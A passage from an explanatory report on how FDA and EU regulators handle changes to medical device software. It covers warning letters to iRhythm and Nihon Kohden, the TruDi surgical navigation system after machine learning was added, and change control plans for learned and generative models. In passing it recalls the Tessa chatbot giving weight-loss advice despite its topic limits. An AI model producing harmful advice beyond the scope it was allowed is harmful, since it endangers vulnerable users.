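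That promotion failed the intended-use test. iRhythm's marketing described "near real-time monitoring", but the cleared device did not report quickly enough for life-threatening arrhythmias. FDA also objected to hardware and firmware changes that raised new risks under B5.2, and said that iRhythm had given too little detail about other changes for it to judge them. The algorithm change was one of several that iRhythm had made since the clearance.

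The regulatory consultancy Innolitics thinks iRhythm more likely tuned a threshold than retrained a model (*A note too far*, 2026). It cites the phrase about events that meet criteria, signs that the algorithm ran on the patch itself, and FDA's use of the question about performance specifications. If FDA had believed that iRhythm had replaced one detection method with another, it could have cited B2, on operating principles, as in the CT example. These are reasonable clues, but "adjusted based on available data" would also describe retraining, and Innolitics concedes that the redactions leave some doubt.

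### The deaths in the warning letter

In its letter, FDA connects two deaths with the Zio AT's transmission limit, not with the algorithm. The device could transmit only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 that it detected automatically, after which it stopped sending data for review. The instructions did not disclose this limit to doctors. Among complaints about the limit, FDA's investigators found two deaths and several serious arrhythmias that nobody had reported to the patients' doctors. iRhythm had known of complaints about the problem since at least 2019. FDA also faulted the company for reporting two deaths to the agency 11 and 13 months after learning of them, when the legal deadline was 30 days.

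FDA does not attribute any injury to the September 2019 adjustment. The adjustment could have interacted with the limit of 500, since an algorithm that flags more events would reach the limit sooner, and FDA found that devices were reaching it more often than expected. But FDA does not link the two, and the public record doesn't show whether the adjustment made the algorithm flag more events or fewer. The established failure is that FDA did not review a change that could have affected patients. FDA's letter doesn't show whether iRhythm, which did not report the adjustment to FDA, told doctors about it.

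### Five years from change to clearance

iRhythm filed two 510(k)s in early 2024. On 21 October iRhythm (2024) announced that FDA had cleared the first, which covered earlier design changes "made to the Zio AT device via letter to file". FDA cleared the second nine days later, for design modifications and labelling updates, and iRhythm said that those enhancements would reach customers in 2025. The algorithm adjustment presumably belongs to the first filing, although the announcement doesn't mention it. A Citi analyst quoted by the trade news site MedTech Dive (2024) called the changes minor and gave the example of a new cellular chip to improve battery life.

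The Zio AT stayed on sale throughout. If the first filing did include the algorithm, patients relied on the adjusted version for about five years before FDA reviewed it. FDA's acceptance of the changes in 2024 could be taken as evidence that iRhythm's engineers had judged them well. But it doesn't show that the company was entitled to skip the review in 2019, because the purpose of the filing is to have someone else check that judgement before patients depend on it.

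The delay hurt iRhythm too. When it announced the second clearance, it postponed the FDA submission for its next monitor to the third quarter of 2025, MedTech Dive reported.

### Nihon Kohden and the silenced alarm

A more recent case depended on one answer in a company's flowchart. Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions makes NetKonnect, patient-monitoring software that detects irregular heart rhythms and sounds alarms. FDA cleared the current version on 29 July 2022, and on 22 October the company added a function that let users silence alarms. This was an ordinary software feature, and nothing in FDA's account suggests that it involved a learned model.

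The company assessed the change, answered "No" to question B2 and wrote a letter to file. An FDA investigator found it during a two-day inspection in February 2026. FDA's *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026), a warning letter dated 12 June, held that silencing alarms changes a control mechanism because it alters how the user controls the device. It warned that staff might miss alarms for life-threatening conditions but reported no case in which they had.

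Nihon Kohden's "No" to B2 is easier to defend than its conclusion that the change didn't need a new 510(k). FDA's general guidance defines a control mechanism as the way in which a device's actions are directed, and one of its examples of a change is moving from analogue to digital control. It lists the way a device presents alarms under B5 instead. Under the companion guidance on software, a company can add a "snooze" button to a dialysis alarm and just document the change, but that alarm is low-risk and sounds again after a set time. In another of the companion's examples, a maker of infusion pumps splits one blockage alarm into two more informative ones and has to file, because the alarm is a safeguard against serious harm. An alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm is clearly that kind of safeguard, so Nihon Kohden could have answered "No" to B2 in good faith and still found a few questions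 later that it needed a new 510(k).

FDA made a second charge under the intended-use test. The company advertised "device-agnostic compatibility", meaning in part that NetKonnect could take data from other manufacturers' equipment. FDA had cleared NetKonnect only for use with Nihon Kohden's own equipment.

The memo recorded the date, the question, the answer and the conclusion, so FDA could identify the exact step it disagreed with. But this helped only once someone outside the company read the memo, 40 months after the change. Cass apparently had no comparable record for Tessa, or at least did not publish one.

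### Vitang's software and Nikkiso's controller

The case of Vitang Technology, a California company that sells clear dental aligners, comes closer to a silent substitution because the company replaced one program with another. Planning software determines the shape of each aligner in the series a patient wears to straighten their teeth. According to FDA's *Vitang Technology LLC* (2023), Vitang switched from a cleared program, Orchestrate 3D, to an uncleared one, iRok OrthoRx 4.0, on 26 November 2019. FDA cleared the aligners two months later, on 30 January 2020, based on a summary that still named Orchestrate 3D.

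The names may have made the switch harder to notice. The summary listed the cleared program's version as "OrthoRx 4", which is nearly identical to the name of its replacement.

Vitang told FDA that it had tested the new program and found it "similar in designing clear aligner treatment plans". FDA answered that companies must test every design change anyway, and that new planning software could alter the aligners' dimensions and the forces they put on teeth. FDA did not describe how either program worked, so it is unknown whether either contained a learned model. FDA reported no injury from the switch.

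Dialysis machines remove excess fluid from the blood. In the cleared version of a machine made by the Japanese company Nikkiso, a health worker adjusted the rate of removal, according to *Device Sponsor Warning Letter* (2021) by the clinical research firm Clinical Pathways. The modified machine adjusted the rate automatically, using what FDA calls an adaptive feedback controller. "Adaptive" here means that the controller responds to measurements during treatment. Fixed formulas can do that, so the word does not show that Nikkiso used a learned model.

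FDA learned of this change sooner than it learned of the others. According to its warning letter of May 2021 (FDA, 2021), it had told Nikkiso in August 2019 that it did not consider the function cleared. The company disputed this, and the warning letter followed 21 months later. FDA closed the matter only in July 2025, when it wrote in *Nikkiso Co, Ltd* (2025) that the company appeared to have addressed the violation. Discovery is evidently only part of the delay, since a regulator that knows about a change can still spend years arguing over whether it needed a filing.

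### Sixty-four letters

In July 2026 Innolitics tried to count how often FDA rejects a company's decision that a change to a device needs no new submission. It collected all 3,621 entries in FDA's online database of warning letters, removed nine duplicates and used AI to classify the rest. It counted 64 letters in which FDA had rejected such a decision. Fourteen of them involved software. In 11 of those the company had changed code or firmware, and in the other three its marketing had expanded the claims about what the software could do.

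None of the 64 letters concerned retraining a cleared model. Only three letters in the whole database explicitly involved AI or machine learning in a device, and all three were about products that FDA had never cleared. So none of the 64 was about adding machine learning to a device already on sale, as happened with the TruDi surgical navigation system.

Innolitics sells advice on these decisions, which gives it a reason to make them look risky. It does not report an error rate for its AI classification. The category is also broader than its description suggests. One of the 14 software letters went to Cue Health, which had gone beyond an *emergency* authorisation for its COVID-19 test. Another went to ZIIP, a maker of facial devices whose firmware revisions were undocumented, so there may have been no written decision for FDA to reject.

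The figure of 64 is rough. In *Warning Letters*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Mullen (2025) found more than eighty letters that appeared to fault companies for changing a device without seeking clearance. They published in February 2025, but Innolitics has only 40 such letters up to the end of 2024. Perhaps the lawyers used a broader definition or older letters, since they note that FDA's public database goes back only to 2020 and recommend commercial databases for earlier years.

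The rise in these letters is clearer than their total number. Innolitics counted two in 2021, 16 in 2023 and nine in the first half of 2026. Seven of the 40 letters from 2021 to 2024 involved software, as did seven of the 24 since. A separate tally, Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026), lists twelve device letters issued from April to June 2026 that FDA had posted by early September. In six of them, FDA alleged a change that needed a new 510(k). The rise may reflect closer attention from FDA rather than worse behaviour by companies.

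Gonzalez and Mullen also observe that FDA sometimes objects less to a change than to the lack of data showing it was harmless. The letter to iRhythm partly fits this pattern, since FDA complained that the company's replies did not explain why the changes could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A better memo would have answered that complaint, but B5.3 would still have been an obstacle for the algorithm change.

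### The letters nobody has read

Innolitics defends the letter to file despite its warnings. It estimates that companies make tens of thousands of these decisions a year, and it takes the figure of only 64 public rejections in five and a half years as a sign that the system works. The practical argument for letters to file is strong, because companies change fonts, fix bugs and replace discontinued parts all the time. If each change needed a 510(k), FDA's reviewers would have less time for dangerous changes, and security patches would reach hospitals late. Innolitics also says it found no letter in which FDA punished a company for a well-documented change that kept the device's cleared performance and use.

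If companies write 20,000 letters to file a year, a low reading of Innolitics' estimate, then 64 rejections amount to about one in 1,700. That is the rate at which FDA publicly reprimands companies, and it would equal the error rate only if FDA read every letter and published every disagreement. Innolitics calls warning letters the tip of the iceberg, because companies settle many disputes quietly after an inspection and investigators never open most of the files. Cass's figure of 0.1 percent for Tessa had a similar problem with its denominator.

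FDA could estimate what share of letters to file are sound by reading a random sample of them, as the specialists could with the sleep coach's replies. None of the published counts uses such a sample. Most letters to file are probably sound, since many cover trivial changes, but the enforcement record isn't enough to establish this.

The absence of any letter about a retrained model is even weaker evidence. Companies may be filing new 510(k)s for retrained models, using plans that FDA authorised in advance, or retraining models under letters to file that no inspector has seen. In the cases above, the inspection came 34 months after the change for iRhythm, 38 for Vitang and 40 for Nihon Kohden. At that pace, FDA would not discover a model that a company quietly retrained in mid-2024 until 2027.

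## The TruDi surgical navigation system: machine learning added to a device already on sale

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during operations on the sinuses and the base of the skull. It went on sale in 2018. In autumn 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched TruDi software that used machine learning, according to the seller's advertising. FDA has since received far more reports of malfunctions and injuries than before, and two patients who had strokes have sued. The public documents examined here don't show whether FDA reviewed the new software before surgeons used it, or whether the software contributed to any injury.

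### How TruDi places an instrument on a scan

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. A surgeon working through the nostrils can't see behind the next wall of bone, so a navigation system shows the instrument's position on a scan taken before the operation.

FDA's public summary for version 2 explains how TruDi does this. An emitter pad produces a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The current depends on where the sensor is in the field, and the software uses it to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. The surgeon also has to line up the scan with the patient, a step called registration, by marking points on the patient's face with a probe. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movements. The screen then shows the tip as an icon on top of the scan. The summary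 calls the method electromagnetic triangulation, which is geometry, and mentions no learned model.

The icon's position is always slightly off. TruDi's error was 0.55 mm on a test bench, where a robot supplied the true positions, and 1.1 mm in a simulated operation. The specification allows 2 mm, measured as a root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. The icon can therefore be a millimetre or two out when the system is working properly, so an injury close to an artery doesn't by itself show that the system malfunctioned.

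### What TruSeg and TruPath added

The 2021 package had two parts, TruSeg and TruPath. According to the launch announcement, reproduced in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, TruSeg automatically labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the patient's CT scan, and TruDi alerts the surgeon when an instrument comes near a labeled structure. TruPath shows the shortest route that doesn't cross bone.

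The announcement attributes "a machine learning algorithm" to the package as a whole. Learned models are commonly used to label anatomy, but conventional route-finding software can find the shortest route through a scan, so TruPath may not contain a learned model of its own. Neither part is generative, because one marks regions of an existing scan and the other draws a line through it.

Acclarent described the package as software for use with TruDi, and the magnetic tracking stayed. The package was therefore added alongside the fixed logic, and the tracking could still pass every old test even if no one had checked any of the labels.

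A wrong label and a wrong position mislead the surgeon in different ways. Suppose TruDi sounds an alert when the instrument's tip is 3 mm from a labelled artery, but the model has drawn the artery's wall 2 mm too far away. The icon marking the tip is in the right place, but the alert sounds only when the tip is 1 mm from the real artery. A surgeon who ignores the label and reads the scan could still notice where the artery is. If the tracking is off by 2 mm instead, the icon is in the wrong place on the scan, and reading the scan carefully won't help.

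### An advertised launch and an incomplete filing record

Acclarent disclosed the change to its customers. It issued the announcement, promoted the features on Twitter and LinkedIn, and planned to present surgeons' experiences with TruDi at two medical conferences that October. Surgeons and hospitals could therefore learn that the software used machine learning. The announcement left out how often TruSeg labels a structure correctly and which company had supplied the model. It is unclear whether patients knew about the change.

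If Acclarent was silent towards anyone, it was towards the regulator, and the evidence on that is incomplete.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The system goes on sale |
| 30 January 2020 | FDA clears version 2 (K192397) |
| Autumn 2021 | Acclarent launches TruSeg and TruPath |
| 23 June 2022 | Erin Ralph's operation |
| 19 May 2023 | Donna Fernihough's operation |
| 23 June 2023 | FDA receives the filing for version 3 (K231862) |
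| 21 July 2023 | FDA clears version 3 |
| 21 September 2023 | Acclarent recalls software version 2.3.1 |

FDA cleared version 3 in 28 days, which suggests that it considered the update modest. FDA's public summary lists the changes from version 2, including sturdier cables, an optional touchpad, "Segmentation manual editing" and "Path to Target 3D visualization". The summary does not mention machine learning or automatic labelling. But surgeons can edit a segmentation only if one already exists, so the software could presumably label anatomy before version 3. The summary lists the path display as new, although Acclarent had announced TruPath about 21 months earlier.

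These documents fit several explanations. Another filing, perhaps under a different product name, may cover the 2021 package; neither summary rules that out. The confidential part of the version 3 filing may describe the model even though the public summary doesn't, in which case surgeons could have used it for 21 months before FDA saw it. Or the manufacturer may have decided in 2021 that no filing was necessary and recorded that decision in a letter to file. Under the rule FDA applied to iRhythm, that decision would be hard to defend for a feature that warns surgeons away from the eyes and brain.

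A device's absence from FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices doesn't prove that it has no AI. FDA builds the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says the list isn't comprehensive, according to Reuters' February 2026 special report, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. A device whose filing summary never uses those terms could easily be missing.

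Acclarent presumably knows the answer. According to the appeals court opinion *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), in 2024 the company's lawyer offered Ralph's lawyer a sworn statement that would name the AI's supplier and address whether FDA had approved its inclusion. Ralph's lawyer wanted a deposition instead, and the opinion doesn't show what the statement would have said.

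FDA could not have learned much about a labelling model from the tests in the version 3 summary. Engineers compared TruDi's positions with a robot's, tested the software's functions, checked electrical safety and ran a simulated operation, in which the error was 1.2 mm. These results are good evidence about the icon's position, but none of the published figures measures how well the software labels anatomy. The manufacturer supplied no clinical data.

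Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI-enabled devices usually satisfy FDA by citing earlier devices that had no AI, and that most don't have to test on patients. FDA's capacity for closer review has since shrunk. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to current and former staff. Those losses came after the TruDi filings, so they didn't affect them. A government spokesperson said FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any others.

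### Eight reports before and a hundred after

In the roughly three years before the AI launch, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events from after the launch. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument.

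Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 24 a year (100 in just over four years), roughly a ninefold increase. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise, but growing use could account for much of it. If hospitals had installed new systems at a steady pace from 2018 and used each one equally often, the average number of operations a year would have been about 3.4 times as high in the second period. With no change in the risk per operation, that would leave a further rise of about 2.7 times to explain. Sales may have grown faster than this, and many hospitals postponed elective surgery in 2020, which would have held down the earlier count. Without the number of operations, nobody can calculate whether the risk to each patient rose.

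The reports are weak evidence about causes. FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that trade secrets are redacted, that one incident can produce several reports, and that reports alone can't establish blame. A lawsuit or recall may also prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. Counts can also shrink on review. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some of the faults it found were in the display of data, which an outsider could not have known from the original reports.

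Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, goes further and says that the TruDi reports "do nothing more" than show that the system was in use when something went wrong. That understates them, because many of the injury reports allege specifically that the system gave a wrong location, and a recurring allegation deserves investigation even if no single report proves it. Integra's claim that there is no credible evidence of a causal link with the AI is better supported, at least by the public material.

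The complaints described in public fit a tracking problem at least as well as a problem with the learned model. If TruDi shows a wrong location, the first suspects are the magnetic tracking, the registration or the stored details of an instrument, which are its conventional parts. A labelling failure would more naturally lead to a complaint like one FDA received in June 2025 about Sonio Detect, a learned model that helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images. That complaint alleged that the software "wrongly labels fetal structures". (The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the product's owner said it indicated no safety issue.) However, a surgeon misled by a wrong label might also say that the system had shown the wrong location.

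### The curette recall

At least one location error came from software. On 21 September 2023 Acclarent warned customers that TruDi could show the tip of the TruDi Curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the affected software as version 2.3.1, with 141 units across 29 states and Washington, DC. The error could prolong surgery, impair a patient's sight, damage the base of the skull or cause a leak of cerebrospinal fluid. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2.

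In its entry, FDA recorded the cause as "Software Design Change" and didn't mention AI, the size of the error, or whether anyone was hurt. An ordinary update could cause this kind of fault. For example, if a programmer had stored the wrong distance between the curette's sensor and its tip, the icon would be off by the same amount in every operation. A tester could catch that error before release by holding each supported instrument at a known position and comparing it with the position shown on the screen.

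The recall makes the rise in reports harder to attribute to machine learning. Leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the skull base appear both in Acclarent's warning and among the injuries that Reuters found, so the curette fault may explain some of the reports. Reuters doesn't break the reports down by instrument or software version. It would help to know which version was running in each case and whether the surgeon was using TruSeg or TruPath. If location errors were just as common in operations without either feature, the learned model would be an unlikely cause.

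### Recalls of AI-enabled devices in general

In a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices to later recalls and measured how soon each recall came. Reuters reports that 60 devices had 182 recalls between them, and that 43 percent of those, about 78, came less than a year after authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

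The finding suggests that many of these devices reach the market with faults that better testing might have caught. It doesn't show that AI caused the faults, because the figures count any recall of a device that contains AI, including one for a bad cable or an ordinary software bug. The share of recalls that happen early is also inflated because many of the devices are new. The number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, and a device authorised in 2024 could not have had a recall in its third year by the time the letter appeared. How much this affects the comparison depends on how the researchers allowed for the devices' ages.

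For a device like TruDi, the method also measures time to recall from the wrong date. FDA lists the curette recall under the January 2020 clearance, so it would count as a recall after nearly four years, although the AI package had been on sale for only about two. Recall data arranged by authorisation date can't be used to tell whether problems follow soon after a company adds a learned model to an older product.

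### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty in Fort Worth, Texas, on 23 June 2022. The date comes from *Incident 1436* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged AI failures. In a balloon sinuplasty, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. According to Ralph's suit, TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. Ralph had a stroke and spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell.

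Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough* page. She alleges in her suit that one of her carotid arteries was damaged and that she had a stroke that day. She also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved issues, and that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential.

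The 80 percent figure could be alarming or harmless, depending on what it measures. If TruSeg had to label only 80 percent of structures correctly, one label in five could be wrong. But engineers often score labelling models by overlap, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. An outline of the right size but 0.8 mm to one side of a 5 mm wide artery would score about 80 percent. That offset is smaller than TruDi's error in simulated operations. The passages that Reuters quotes from the suit don't include the measure Acclarent used.

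Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. FDA's version 2 summary partly supports this, since it names Biosense Webster (Israel) as the physical manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. But FDA addressed the version 3 clearance to Acclarent, and the recall entry lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer". The public documents don't show which company decided in 2021 whether the AI package needed a filing.

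The strokes may have had causes other than TruDi. In her petition to investigate the case, Ralph raised the possibilities that Dean was negligent, that the doctor monitoring her nerves during surgery was negligent, or that the device was defective. Because Dean performed both operations, the second stroke is not independent evidence against TruDi. Dean was also a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His attorney said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

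Ralph's lawyer told the Texas court that surgeons had been ending up in the wrong places since Acclarent added AI, and cited a recall. If the lawyer meant the September 2023 recall, it doesn't explain Ralph's injury, because it covered the curette and Dean was using a balloon. The lawyer also said Acclarent added AI "a couple of years" before the operation, but it did so about nine months before.

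Ralph tried to find out more before suing. Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*, dates her request to 15 August 2023. A trial court ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents, but the appeals court overturned the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline to sue. Walker explained that Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning Acclarent at that stage outweighed the burden. The court did not decide whether the AI was defective. Yeary (2024), writing on a blog that takes the defence side in such cases, approved of the ruling, arguing that plaintiffs should commit to a lawsuit before they see a company's files. That protects companies from speculative searches, but it also means that a patient who wants to know whether FDA reviewed a software change may have to sue to find out, unless the company volunteers the answer, as Acclarent offered to do here.

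Ralph then sued in Dallas County, and Fernihough's suit is in federal court in Fort Worth. Both suits were continuing in February 2026. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth asked both sides in a suit over AI-guided surgery tools to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). That suit appears to be Fernihough's.

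If the hospitals have kept the patients' scans and someone has kept the right version of the software, experts could run TruSeg on the scans to see how it labelled the anatomy, because a model with frozen parameters should label the same scan the same way each time. They would also need to know whether Dean had the feature switched on. A rerun could not show where TruDi drew the balloon during surgery. That would require positions recorded at the time, but FDA's version 3 summary lists patient data archiving as "Not supported" in version 2.

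## Approving model changes in advance: US change plans and the EU test of substantial modification

The Zio AT and TruDi cases both raise the question of whether a manufacturer should have gone back to FDA before changing its software. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers settle this in advance with a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future changes to a device and the tests each one must pass. If FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new filing. Such a plan suits retraining a model that FDA has already reviewed, but it is a poor fit for replacing fixed rules with a generative model. The generative model brings risks that the old device didn't have and that FDA is still working out how to test.

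### What the statute allows

The legal basis for change plans is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code). It covers both 510(k) devices and the higher-risk devices that need full FDA approval. FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device on two conditions. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell an inadequate product on a promise to improve it later. With the changes, the device must also remain substantially equivalent to its *predicate*, the older device FDA compared it with.

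If a company has changed its device under a plan, another clause lets other manufacturers compare their products only with the version that existed before those changes. Otherwise FDA could clear a new product because it resembled software the agency had never examined.

*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that FDA had accepted some change plans before Congress passed the law. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt such plans.

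### The three parts of a plan

FDA's current advice on change plans for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. A plan has three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists each change and the performance the company expects from it. The company also states how often it will update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA wants the description to list only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Its examples are retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting data from a new make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

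The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Developers must not have access to the test data while building the model. The company sets the pass marks beforehand and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a change fails, the company must record the failure and must not release the change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

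In the *impact assessment*, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination. It also considers effects on the rest of the device, because a retrained model might disrupt hardware it controls.

### A worked example with a patient monitor

FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor. A learned, non-generative model tracks signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) may fall below the original's by no more than a fixed margin.

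FDA gives the limits as letters rather than numbers, so suppose that the original model catches 90 percent of episodes and the margin is 3 points. The company then has to show that the retrained model catches at least 87 percent. If the retrained model catches 1,780 of 2,000 test episodes, or 89 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87.6 to 90.4 percent, and the model passes. If it catches 356 of 400, also 89 percent, it fails, because the smaller sample widens the interval and the lower end falls to about 85.9 percent.

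The comparison with the original also matters. If each version only had to come within 3 percentage points of the one before, five updates that each lost 2 points could lower sensitivity from 90 percent to 80 percent without failing any test.

In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the company wants to advertise this. FDA would require a new filing, because the plan included neither that claim nor a way to test it.

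### What users and FDA learn about each change

FDA recommends that the label state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised change plan. As the company makes changes, it should update the label to describe what changed and how well the device now performs. The public summary of the 510(k) should describe the planned changes and how the company will test them. Companies may leave out trade secrets. Most of this is only a recommendation, although the statute lets FDA require labelling as part of a plan. Even so, a clinic would learn much more from these disclosures than NEDA says it learned about Tessa.

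The company does not notify FDA when it releases a change under its plan. It keeps the test results in its own files and summarises the changes in its next submission, if it makes one. A plan resembles a letter to file in this respect, but FDA has already accepted the test and the pass mark, so the company can't decide afterwards that a failing result is good enough. A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal.

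### Could a plan cover the sleep coach's new model?

Suppose FDA has cleared the sleep coach with its 200 written replies, and the supplier wants a plan that would allow a generative model to write the replies instead.

FDA's guidance on AI plans covers only software that already implements an AI model, and the old coach may contain none. The statute is broader, and agency staff said in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that it applies to all types of device. FDA's advice for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026, although finishing it was on the agency's priority list for that fiscal year. So the supplier could ask FDA to approve a plan but would have only draft advice on how to write one.

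The plan would have to keep the coach within its intended use. The product would still coach adults who sleep badly, but a generative model can also answer questions about sleeping pills, even if the supplier doesn't advertise that ability. The supplier could block such topics and include a test of the block in the plan, although Cass's topic limits did not stop Tessa's weight-loss advice.

Substantial equivalence is a bigger obstacle. A 510(k) device may use different technology from its predicate only if the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a coach sends approved text, a reviewer would ask whether it picked the right reply. If the coach writes its own text, the reviewer would also ask whether the reply is true and whether it could harm this particular user. FDA (2026) warned that generative devices "may introduce unique risks when compared to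 traditional software". An FDA reviewer could reasonably refuse the plan on this ground alone.

The supplier must also describe the change in advance. "Replace the rules with a language model" is too vague. A usable description would specify the model and its version, its instructions, the filters on its output and the topics it may discuss. A supplier that can provide all this probably has the model already, and might as well test it and file a new 510(k) now. If the model doesn't exist yet, the supplier can't describe it well enough for a plan. A plan would be more useful after that 510(k), to cover later updates to the generative model.

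Those later updates are hard to specify if another company hosts the model. The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the model's developer, not the device maker, may initiate a change. The plan binds the device maker, but the device maker can follow it only if its contract with the host fixes the model version or guarantees notice and time for testing.

### Testing a device that writes its own answers

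The last requirement is a test that can show the changed device is still safe. For the patient monitor, the test needs two numbers, and doctors can largely agree on which patients were unstable. Specialists would have to agree on what counts as a harmful reply before they could test the sleep coach.

They would then need a pass mark. For a limit of one harmful reply in a thousand, they would again need about 3,000 replies, none of them harmful. Two specialists who read 200 in a couple of days would need about six weeks, so they could not keep up with monthly updates. The test would also reject many good models. A model that gives one harmful reply in 2,000, half the limit, would have only about a 22 percent chance of passing. A larger sample with a few failures allowed would reject fewer such models, but would take even longer to read.

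FDA has not settled how to test such products. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative devices in general in November 2024 and ones for mental health a year later. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and that it doesn't address whether FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

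*Regulating a Moving Target*, by the regulatory specialist Lenz (2026), gives the fullest account. FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through *shadow deployment*, in which the device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. The sleep coach's new model could draft replies to real messages for a month while patients kept receiving replies from the old version, and specialists could compare the two. This would test the model on unusual messages from real patients that a benchmark might miss.

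According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), companies would fix the scope, scoring and pass marks before testing, as a change plan also requires. But Lenz objects that FDA never discusses how a company should write the design requirements that those pass marks come from. This is a serious gap for a change plan, because a company can set a numerical limit on harmful replies, but without a stated requirement behind it, neither the company nor FDA can explain why that limit is safe enough.

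FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could include repeated benchmarks and clinicians' review of a sample of real answers. Monitoring would help with hosted models because, as Lenz points out, US quality rules require new verification when a company changes its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. A monthly sample would probably have caught Tessa's weight-loss advice, though only after some users had read it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* treats this trade as the most important idea in FDA's paper, and Innolitics' author had asked the advisory committee for it. Lenz is more doubtful, because FDA has offered similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them.

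For hosted models, FDA suggests a voluntary master file in which a model's developer would confidentially describe the model, its training data and its commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials notes that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

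In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is no precedent for attaching a change plan to such a device. FDA has since received more than 500 comments on its paper, offering widely varied advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### The European tests

In the European Union, companies called *notified bodies* review most medical devices above the lowest risk class. For the highest-risk devices, a manufacturer needs the notified body's approval before making a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other devices, it must tell the notified body about any planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices.

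The term "significant change" comes from the transitional provisions of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. These let devices certified under the older directives stay on sale for a limited time, as long as their design and purpose do not change significantly. EU guidance treats a changed algorithm as a typical significant change, and a bug fix that creates no new risk as a typical minor one. A sleep coach sold under these provisions would almost certainly stop qualifying for them if its supplier replaced the matching rules with a generative model.

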